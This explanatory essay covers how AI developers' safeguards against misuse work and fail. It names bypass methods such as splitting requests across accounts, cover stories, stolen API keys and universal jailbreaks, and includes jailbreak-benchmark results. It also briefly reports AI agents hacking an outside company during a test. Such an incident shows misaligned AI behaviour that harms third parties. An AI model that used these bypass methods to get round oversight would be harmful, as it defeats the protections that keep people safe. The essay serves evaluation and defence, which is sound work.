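# Judging whether an AI developer's safeguards were adequate

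## What protects a deployed AI model, and the ways protection fails

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. A model that can repair a hospital's software can also help someone break into it, so developers add safeguards to stop or detect harmful use. People regularly get past them. When a crime follows, victims, regulators and courts want to know whether the developer had done enough, and the answer depends a good deal on which safeguard failed and how.

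The harm at issue is misuse, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. The paper separates misuse from misalignment, in which the system itself knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions an example of misalignment. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, compromised an outside company's systems while taking a hacking test, without any criminal user involved. To guard against misalignment, a developer has to watch what its own model does, even inside its own laboratories, whereas guarding against misuse requires working out what a stranger wants. Blaming a developer for misuse also requires deciding how much of the criminal's conduct it should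 have anticipated.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user gives a model the code for a web shop's login page and asks it to find a flaw and write a program that uses the flaw to get in. The user may be a thief, or may work for the shop, which wants to fix the flaw before anyone else finds it. The request is worded the same in both cases. It is called dual-use because it serves a defender and an attacker equally well.

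Developers learn little about a user from an ordinary paid account, so they now ask for more information before allowing risky work. Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* show a government photo ID, describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Individuals can get the lowest tier of approval, which covers tasks like analysing malware. Writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) requires a higher tier, which is open only to organisations and normally limited to 75 users in each. OpenAI runs a similar scheme called Daybreak, with Blue and Red levels, and its newest models refuse fewer requests only for users at the Red level.

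An identity check establishes who applied, but not what that person will do later or whether they are the one typing. The most important question for the web shop is whether its owner agreed to the test. Anthropic asks in-house testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The checks can also go wrong at the developer's end. OpenAI, for example, withdrew access from some individual Blue accounts after a technical fault in its verification process.

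The next safeguard is the model itself, which the developer has trained to refuse certain requests. It can judge a request only from the conversation and whatever the developer's systems add to it. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models an instruction to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and wipe the access logs. All three refused when the instruction followed one opening line and carried it out when it followed another. An attacker can write whichever opening line works, so the researchers propose ignoring stated purpose and judging the technical content. They would weigh how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much damage that attack could do and how much expertise it takes against how useful the answer is to defenders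 and how often they need it. This works well for the password files, since few defenders have reason to wipe the logs. It helps less with the web shop, where honest testers want the same help as the thief.

Honest users can also make a refusal more likely by saying they are authorised. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 prompts from an American student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 21.8% of the prompts in which the student mentioned being authorised and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention from the first group, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models were from 2024, and current ones may do much better. But a liar can claim authorisation as easily as an honest user, so a model has no good way to treat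 the claim as a reason to help.

Filters check requests to the model and its answers for signs of prohibited help. They are usually classifiers, which are smaller AI systems. Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests to its Claude Fable 5 model into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign work such as reading logs. The web-shop request falls into two of them. Finding a flaw that other tools could find is low-risk dual use, while writing the exploit is high-risk, and Anthropic means to block the exploit. Anthropic concedes that legitimate high-risk requests differ from harmful ones only in who is doing the work and with whose permission, which a classifier can't determine from the text alone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company responds with a "safety margin", setting the filter to block some requests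 it believes are harmless so that fewer harmful ones slip through. A wider margin improves security but causes more false refusals, meaning blocks on legitimate work.

An attacker might split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. He could ask on Monday what one function does, and on Wednesday, from a second account, how functions of that type tend to break. To catch this, a developer has to store conversations and compare them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this need as the reason for keeping data for 30 days, starting with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a technique that summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

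*AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil, argues that judging an account afterwards is far easier than judging a request as it arrives. The analyst has perhaps hundreds of queries to go on, and sometimes the attack itself as evidence of intent. The drawbacks are delay and loss of privacy. Many firms in regulated industries found it hard to let a developer hold their data, so Anthropic is building a version for them that keeps the records in the customer's own storage and sends warnings to the customer's own staff. The developer's employees may then never see a conversation that a court later wants to discuss. It is also unclear how well monitoring works in general. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers disclosed too little for anyone to tell, and developers' published case reports show that monitoring catches some misuse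 but do not show what share it catches.

When monitoring finds a problem, the developer can warn the user, close the account, or repair the safeguard. A banned user can try to return under another name. Repairing the safeguard affects all users, including harmless ones. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier to close a bypass (a successful attempt to get prohibited help despite the safeguards) that Amazon researchers had reported. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

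Developers stack these layers because none is reliable alone. If two layers each miss one attack in ten, for unrelated reasons, together they miss one in a hundred. They miss more than that if the attacks that beat one layer also tend to beat the other. A cover story that works on the model may well get past the filter too, and Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions tests in which layered protections failed once attackers wrote prompts aimed at each filter in turn.

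### Models that run on someone else's computer

Nearly all of this assumes a hosted model, one that runs on computers controlled by the developer or its partners. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it privately. The developer then has no accounts to check or close and no traffic to monitor, and filters run only if the user installs them. The only protections that remain are those the developer trained into the model, and users can train it further. Help Net Security notes that limited extra training can often undo current methods for removing unsafe knowledge.

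AI Snake Oil holds that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside the model, for instance in email scanners that catch phishing regardless of who wrote it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of this but rejects it as a general rule, because some measures make sense inside the model and others around it. The reply seems right for hosted models, whose developers can be asked about both kinds. The developer of an open-weight model gives up most of the safeguards around it by publishing it, so reviewers should judge the decision to release it, given what the developer knew about its abilities at the time.

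### Five ways to fail

A developer's safeguards may not cover a harmful use at all. For example, a man might ask a chatbot for forty affectionate messages written as an engineer on an oil rig, then send them to lonely people to get their savings. No filter stops him because the developer built none for romantic messages, and the strength of its hacking filters is irrelevant. (Anthropic places fraud and scams outside its cyber classifiers and leaves some such activities to separate ones.) Judging the developer's choice of scope means asking whether it could have foreseen the use and whether it could have covered it without too great a burden. The second question is often the harder one. AI Snake Oil points out that a phishing email looks like an ordinary email because the malicious content is on the page it links to, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary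 ones too.

Safeguards can fail even when a developer has planned for ransomware. A user might say he is preparing exercises for a training course, ask for the encryption routine in one chat and the part that spreads it through a network in another, and join the pieces himself. Since this developer foresaw the use and tried to stop it, the judgment depends on how much skill and time the bypass took and how much it unlocked. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and if that is right, a bypass alone doesn't show that the safeguards were inadequate. A trick that yields one answer after weeks of expert effort is weak evidence against a developer, while a universal jailbreak, one method that gets the model to answer nearly every prohibited request in an area, is much stronger evidence, especially if an amateur can find it in an afternoon.

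A safeguard can also fail because the developer responds too slowly to misuse it has detected. Suppose an account spends Monday mapping a company's network. A monitor flags it that night, the thief copies the company's customer records on Tuesday, and a reviewer opens the flag on Thursday. To judge the delay, an assessor needs to know when there were enough signs to act on, how long the developer took from that point, and whether it had assigned enough people to review flags. The judgment depends heavily on when the delay is counted from. The first message that looks sinister to someone who knows the outcome may have come days before the first one that should have worried a reviewer at the time.

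A criminal may also use somebody else's access. Suppose a payroll firm publishes code without removing its API key, the secret string that lets its programs use the model. A thief who copies the key can then use the model as if he were the firm. If the firm has approval for security work, he may also inherit its relaxed safeguards. The firm is partly at fault, but the developer is still responsible for how easy its keys were to steal, how long they stayed valid, and whether it looked for customers whose behaviour suddenly changed. Anthropic requires organisations in its verification programme to replace keys at least every seven days, which limits a thief to a week unless he can steal the next key too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. A single case like this can call for more than one of these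 judgments, because it involves both the theft and the time the attacker went unstopped.

Last, the developer may have known about the weakness. For example, a researcher might report in March that pasting a certain paragraph ahead of any request disables the filter. The developer schedules the repair for the autumn release, and in June a gang uses the paragraph. This is usually the worst position for a developer, since nobody has to guess what it could have foreseen. Even so, a report doesn't always oblige the developer to fix the weakness immediately, because some bypasses unlock only what free tools already do, and a hasty repair may block a lot of legitimate work. The judgment depends on when the weakness was reported, how serious it was, how burdensome a fix would have been, and what the developer did in the meantime.

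### What a crime proves, and what silence proves

A crime committed with a model does not by itself show that the safeguards were inadequate. Suppose one safeguard stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, a much worse one stops only 900, and criminals make 5,000 independent attempts against each. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%, for the better safeguard and practically 100% for the worse one. An investigator who knows only that an attempt succeeded therefore has almost no way to tell which safeguard was in place. The expected number of successes does differ, 5 against 500, but to use that difference the investigator must know how many attempts were made as well as how many succeeded. Real attempts also aren't independent, because someone who finds a working method will use it again.

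Sometimes a safeguard works and the harm happens anyway. OpenAI describes a user who asked its model to help plan a covert influence campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

Investigators are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how foreseeable a known outcome was. They see the few conversations that mattered, in order and with the outcome known, whereas the developer had them scattered among everyone else's. A partial remedy is to judge by the standard of the time, as Anthropic does in a draft scale for rating bypasses. Its example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw that month would have rated as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same bypass today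 rates zero because every scanner detects the flaw. The rule can also count against a developer, since help that is trivial now may have been dangerous when the model gave it.

A clean record doesn't prove that safeguards were adequate either. Nobody capable may have tried yet, or someone may have succeeded and kept quiet or escaped the developer's monitoring. Outsiders mostly learn of the cases that developers choose to publish, and Anthropic says the ones in its September 2026 report are notable rather than typical. Anthropic also says in the report that it found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, the most capable and most heavily guarded it sells. Strong safeguards would explain that, but so would attackers preferring less guarded models. Fable 5 had also been on general sale for only about two months of the period the report covers.

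## Deciding in advance how much protection is enough

A fair judgment of whether safeguards were adequate requires a statement, made before release, of what they had to achieve. Whether a crime occurred isn't enough to settle the question. No safeguard would prevent all misuse, so the statement has to specify how much misuse the developer will accept, and companies are understandably reluctant to put that in writing.

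### Five steps from a rule to a justification

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests AI models and their safeguards. Its February 2025 *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a five-step procedure.

The developer starts by stating its requirements. Most companies already have a usage policy with rules such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks". The institute asks them to turn each rule into a requirement they must meet, such as "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model". It also recommends stating which attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them. For the web shop's login page, the requirement might be that an amateur with an ordinary account and one weekend can't get a working exploit for a flaw that free scanners miss. If a professional gang gets one after two months of work, the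 safeguards have still met that requirement, though a critic might fairly argue that the requirement was too weak.

Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use, which the institute sorts by purpose. System safeguards stop someone who already has access from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep dangerous people out, and maintenance safeguards keep the others working as attacks change. Sorting them this way makes gaps easier to see. For example, a company with strong filters but nobody assigned to update them would have nothing listed under maintenance.

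The third step is gathering evidence that the safeguards work. It can come from red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to defeat the safeguards, or from running a fixed set of harmful prompts and counting the refusals. The fixed set is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it mostly measures resistance to attacks somebody has already thought of. The institute wants outsiders either to collect the evidence or to check what the developer collected.

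The fourth step is a plan to retest at regular intervals, because new bypasses keep appearing. In the last step, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to. The institute sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

A developer could set a weak requirement, follow all five steps, and pass. The steps don't specify which measure of safeguard strength to use, or what score on it corresponds to a given level of risk. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a later post from the AI Security Institute, takes up both questions.

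### Measuring effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated threshold, T, which might be a number of deaths or dollars of damage a year. The developer argues that the risk could exceed T only if the model helped novices along one particular route to large-scale harm, that the safeguards and the company's procedures keep this risk under T, and that the safeguards will stay in place. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer must show separately that the model adds little to what states and professional gangs can do.

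The measurement begins with a list of harmful requests that covers each stage of the crime. Experts on the threat write the list and keep it from the team that builds the safeguards, who might otherwise tune their filters to the test. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests. They may start with the easiest requests, reword or split requests, or use bypasses they find online or buy on black markets. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The developer then plots a curve for each red-teamer, showing requests fulfilled against hours spent.

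Much of the paper is about making sure red-teamers try hard during those hours. Red-teamers who own shares in the developer would profit from finding nothing, so the imaginary developer excludes them and pays the others a bonus for success. It also drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, to keep those who remain from getting bored and making less effort.

Account bans need a separate test. If the developer banned its red-teamers, they would spend their time opening new accounts rather than looking for weaknesses. The developer instead tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. Another team tries to get past the identity checks to measure how much time to add, and experts adjust the figure to account for illegal methods that the team can't try.

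The imaginary developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on any bypass it has spotted. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, before the next repair, but a real novice can use only a few answers a day and has to do other work in between. The test therefore triggers a repair after every three fulfilled requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

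### Turning effort into harm

Thirty hours of effort may be plenty of protection or hardly any, depending on who wants the help and how badly. To find out, Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model, where uplift means the extra harm people can do with the AI model compared with the tools they would otherwise use. It needs four quantities:

- a, the number of attempts a year
- D, the average damage from a successful attempt
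- f(t), the distribution of the time t that attackers are willing to put in
- p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t

The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers, counting each by how long they keep going. The developer calculates R twice, once with p(t) for a world without its model and once with p(t) for the model behind its safeguards, and subtracts:

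U = R(with the guarded model) − R(without the model)

The subtraction means that the developer doesn't answer for harm that would have happened anyway. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the model contains the success curve for an unguarded model, but its definitions show that this is a slip.)

The red-teamers' hours come in through p(t). Say a novice makes Q requests a day and needs E(r) extra days to get r of them past the safeguards. Then

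p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

At five requests a day, a novice needs ten days to make 50 requests to an unguarded model. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the novice needs 30 days to reach the same chance of success. A novice who gives up after 25 days does not reach it.

### A thousand would-be attackers

In a simpler, invented example of the calculation, 1,000 people a year would like a model's help with break-ins. Of these, 700 would spend at most 1 hour trying to get past the safeguards, 250 would spend at most 20 hours, and 50 would spend at most 200 hours. Two in every hundred people who get the help commit a break-in they couldn't have managed otherwise, at a cost of $100,000 to the victim. Each person who gets through therefore adds $2,000 of expected harm. The developer has decided to accept up to $250,000 of expected harm a year.

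| Time the bypass takes | People who get the help in a year | Expected added harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 7 hours | 300 | $600,000 |
| 30 hours | 50 | $100,000 |

Only the 30-hour safeguards pass. Lengthening the bypass from 7 hours to 19 would achieve nothing here, because the 250 people in the middle group would still complete it. Lengthening it to 21 hours would stop all of them. Real attackers' limits presumably don't fall into such neat groups, but an extra hour still matters only to the extent that it makes people give up. Testers can measure how long a bypass takes fairly directly, but they have no similar way to measure how long a criminal would keep trying.

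Now one of the 50 posts the 30-hour bypass on a forum. Everyone else can copy it in ten minutes, and the safeguards go from the bottom row of the table to the top one. While the bypass works, people get through at a rate of 1,000 a year instead of 50. The damage depends on how quickly the developer notices and repairs it. If it works for a fraction x of the year, the number of people served is

50 × (1 − x) + 1,000 × x

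If the repair takes one week, that comes to about 68 people and $136,000. If it takes a month, the totals are about 129 people and $258,000, which is over the limit. These safeguards are therefore adequate by the developer's own standard only if published bypasses work for less than 29 days a year in total, and a test before release can't establish that.

Even this is probably too optimistic, because the formula assumes that people who gave up earlier stay away. If the post appeared at the start of December, about 870 people who had given up since January might try again.

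The table also treats all 1,000 people as equally dangerous. If the 50 patient ones succeed 40% of the time, they account for 20 break-ins a year, while the other 950 account for 19. The 30-hour safeguards would then stop 95% of the people but only about half of the harm. Clymer and colleagues' version allows for this, because in it the chance of success rises with the time an attacker spends.

### After release

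Their imaginary developer follows three policies. It releases a model only if the estimated risk is below T. It keeps red-teaming afterwards, pays for reports of new bypasses, and buys bypasses on black markets once a novice could afford them. When the estimate is on track to exceed T, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

To check that a month is short enough, the paper simulates a deployment in which attempts start at random times and a universal jailbreak that nobody can fix suddenly appears. Risk rose and then settled at a higher level, but it took three months to cross the threshold. The delay comes from the type of crime, because the paper counts only attempts that take the novice more than two weeks of work, so people who are partway through when the jailbreak appears still have a lot to do.

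A break-in at a web shop may take an evening, and in the invented example the harm starts on the day of the forum post because the help is immediately useful. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow when a jailbreak lets someone do large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open question. Their method seems better suited to weapons projects that take months than to most hacking. For quick crimes, a developer would need to be able to cut off access within hours or show that the risk stays acceptable even when a bypass is already public.

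### How three developers decide

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, documents that explain how they manage the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI handles lesser harms through other policies, so the framework has little relevance to most crimes a court is likely to see. In cybersecurity, a model counts as "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It counts as "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it is released, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

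OpenAI's staff compile a report on how severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each route to harm, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or a person they designate, then decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without them, but a committee of the board can review the decision and the board can reverse it.

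OpenAI's framework allows three kinds of argument that safeguards against misuse are adequate: users can't get the harmful help, monitoring will stop them before the harm grows too large, or the people with access can be trusted. Possible tests measure how often red-teamers succeed with given resources, how long a known jailbreak takes to patch, and how many accounts a tester can open without detection. An uplift calculation would need much the same figures. OpenAI's procedure includes setting an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but the framework doesn't specify any thresholds, and OpenAI calls the list of tests illustrative.

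In September 2026 OpenAI had to apply all this to Astra, the first model it has placed at the Critical level. Its 2025 framework contained no standard for safeguards at that level. The framework committed OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified one, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that Astra might already be at the threshold. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. OpenAI said the safeguards had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carry out whole attacks on hardened targets, and it concluded that they were sufficient.

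Part of the evidence was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, a large improvement on the 59% refused by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model two days later, added that the company had retested bypasses from earlier rounds and run new automated attacks. Filters and monitoring also back up the model's own refusals. But a refusal rate doesn't measure how many hours a determined person needs to get past the safeguards, and the announcement didn't say what rate OpenAI would have considered too low. Outsiders can therefore tell that Astra is harder to misuse than its predecessor, but not whether its safeguards are adequate.

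Anthropic used to have something closer to an advance rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy tied levels of capability to required protections and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model that was far enough below the danger thresholds, or one that had crossed them if the next level of safeguards was ready. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with a substantially different one, which it said kept what had worked and made its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The blogger Zvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on, and he saw flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

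The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and provides for Risk Reports and outside reviews of them. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has been able to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. The new approach appears to rely more on a written case that others can criticise and less on protections fixed in advance. That may produce better decisions about a particular model, but it also makes it harder to point afterwards to a rule that the company broke.

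Google DeepMind comes closest to Clymer and colleagues' approach, at least in form. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the September 2025 version required a safety case review before the release or large internal rollout of a model that had reached certain levels. Teams had to show that they had identified the risks and reduced them to an acceptable level, so how demanding the review was depended on how much risk the reviewers would accept. Google DeepMind (2025) said its process includes explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the April update, added Tracked Capability Levels and a section on governance. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged it an improvement overall but found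 the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on internal judgment.

### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

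The scores on individual criteria are more useful here than the totals. OpenAI scored 75% for describing in words what its misuse safeguards must achieve, the highest of the twelve companies. No company scored above 10% for expressing this in numbers. Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments such as keeping the success rate of jailbreaks below 1%, and found none. No company scored above 25% for showing that its safeguards meet its own thresholds, or for having outsiders verify that they do. Several gave some account of the harm they want to prevent, but none combined its severity with an acceptable probability.

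These grades have several limitations. The researchers looked only at the frameworks, so a company with excellent unpublished practices could score badly. They also graded whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a uselessly lax threshold could still earn marks. Their benchmark is deliberately ambitious for such a young industry. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Rankings also vary with the method. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% here, while AI Lab Watch, which used a broader range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Anthropic's score is for a policy it has since replaced. The lack of numerical thresholds is a more reliable finding than any of the rankings because it hardly depends on how the researchers weighted their criteria.

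### When the company sets the standard

All of this leaves a company to decide how safe the product it sells has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk would fit a model of any capability and so has almost no content.

In the companies' defence, somebody has to propose the first standard, and the developer knows most about the model. A published standard also gives outsiders something to hold the company to. Stelling and colleagues note that an explicit limit on risk makes it visible when a company weakens its standards, and California can now fine large developers for violating their own frameworks. But this defence works only if the standard is specific enough for a violation to be clear. "No amateur gets a working exploit in under 30 hours" would be a useful test and "sufficiently minimize"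 a poor one, whoever wrote them. Vagueness seems to me a greater fault than companies writing their own standards, and fines may encourage it, because a company can lower its risk of being fined by committing to less.

OpenAI's clause on rivals makes the problem harder. It lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back that up. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

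There is a sound argument for relaxing safeguards when a rival's model is less protected. If a rival released an equally capable model whose safeguards took ten minutes to bypass, all 1,000 would-be attackers could use it instead. OpenAI's safeguards, which take 30 hours to bypass, would then prevent very little harm while still getting in the way of honest users. Relaxing them would add almost no harm beyond what the rival's model already allowed.

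But the rival can make the same calculation about OpenAI. Each company then finds that its own model adds next to no harm, even though all 1,000 people get the help and the damage is $2 million a year. Having to stay more protective than the rival slows the decline in safeguards, but it isn't difficult to improve on safeguards that can be bypassed in ten minutes. Stelling and colleagues object that such clauses, which they also found in Anthropic's earlier policy, tie safety to what the industry does instead of to the amount of risk. OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards suffice. A careless competitor could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or making the announcement it requires.

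### When the inputs are guesses

A numerical standard would be more specific, but the numbers may not deserve much trust. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and say that some of its assumptions are false. It assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, although a famous jailbreak might well attract new attackers. The only evidence they list for four of the safety case's claims is expert assessment. These include the claims that the list of harmful requests resembles what real attackers would ask for and that the uplift model errs on the safe side.

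In the invented example, whether the 30-hour safeguards pass can depend on a guess. If 150 of the 1,000 people, rather than 50, are willing to spend 200 hours, the safeguards let through $300,000 of harm a year and fail. They also fail if only 50 are willing but the average break-in costs $300,000. A red-teaming exercise could not rule out either figure, however well the developer ran it.

The paper responds that an uncertain model is usually better than none, and that a developer can choose inputs that overstate the risk. It acknowledges that choosing cautiously has drawbacks. Doubling the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do would turn an estimate of $100,000 into $800,000. A company that applied such margins everywhere would block many harmless releases, and its managers might stop listening to the warnings.

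A developer can compare two sets of safeguards without knowing the number of attempts or the damage per success, because both multiply everything else in the formula and cancel out. Safeguards that take 30 hours to bypass let through a sixth of the harm that 7-hour safeguards do, whether each break-in does $1,000 or $1 million of damage. The comparison still depends on the guess about attackers' patience, and it can't show that the remaining harm is acceptable. The calculation is therefore more reliable for choosing between safeguards than for deciding whether to release the model at all.

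A company that skips the calculation still has to guess how many people will attack its safeguards, how long they will persist and what they could do. If it releases a model on the grounds that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, outsiders cannot see those guesses. Clymer and colleagues put a version of their model online that lets anyone change the inputs. A developer could publish its own figures in the same way, leaving out details that would help attackers. A critic who expected 150 patient attackers could then identify exactly which figure they disputed.

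## Measuring how hard safeguards are to get past

The uplift calculation depends on how long attackers take to get help despite the safeguards, but most published tests measure something easier to count, usually the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that get a prohibited answer. Some testers instead record how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, or check how good the model's answers still are after a bypass. An assessor also needs to know how long the developer takes to detect misuse that gets through, and the rate of false refusals, since a model that refused every request would be secure but useless. Safeguards can do well on some of these measures and badly on others.

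### What a success rate counts

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 requests for help with break-ins and gets five useful answers. The resulting 5% means little until we know how often the tester tried each request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison in which one bypass method scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. The researchers behind the comparison had generated 392 answers to each request with the first method and kept the most promising one. With the rival they had generated a single answer. If a request has a chance p of working on each try, the chance that it works at least once in K tries is

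1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. A weak method can therefore have a high success rate if the tester tries it enough times. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to an older model, Llama 2, without any bypass method. When they counted a request as successful if any of 50 answers was harmful, the success rate was 83%.

The result also depends on which requests are tested. Some of those 160 supposedly harmful requests came from a category on adult content, and one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering that request wouldn't violate any sensible reading of any company's policy, but it still counts as a successful attack.

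Then someone has to grade the answers, and the grader is often another AI model. Call the true success rate α. If the grader recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures, the rate it reports will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, a grader that is right 80% of the time on both can still produce different success rates. On the first model, it might recognise 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly count 30% of the failed ones as successes, giving a measured success rate of 60%. On the second, it might recognise 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly count 16% of the failed ones, giving 46%. A reader would conclude that the second model was safer, when the only difference is in the mix of errors the grader makes on each model.

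### Nothing in 300 tries

A developer may report that testers made 300 attempts and none succeeded. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The result therefore rules out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. (After n attempts with no successes, the 95% upper limit is approximately 3/n.) At a true rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

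To be 95% confident that an attacker who can make 100 tries has no more than a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards, a tester would need to make about 5,840 tries without succeeding once. For an attacker who can make 1,000 tries, the tester would need about ten times as many.

These calculations assume that the tries are independent and resemble what attackers will do. Rewording one trick 300 times is closer to one independent try than to 300. Real attackers also ask around for methods that work rather than picking them at random.

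Very different safeguards can also have the same average attack success rate. In one model, every request might have a 1% chance of getting through each time. In another, 1% of requests might always get through and the rest never. A thief who needs one particular exploit and asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it from the first model and a 1% chance from the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2. As they made its answers more random, the success rate on a single try stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the rate for the best of 49 tries climbed because more requests had at least a small chance of working. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak tests, but that figure doesn't show whether a few requests always get through or every request has a modest chance. Someone who can retry would find the second weakness much more useful.

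### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test has the advantage that every model faces the same attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used one to compare models from four companies last summer. They collected 67 bypass techniques, mostly from public sources, that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas.

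| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 combinations chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

For the two models whose safeguards held, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates a cost of at least $14,000. All these costs assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

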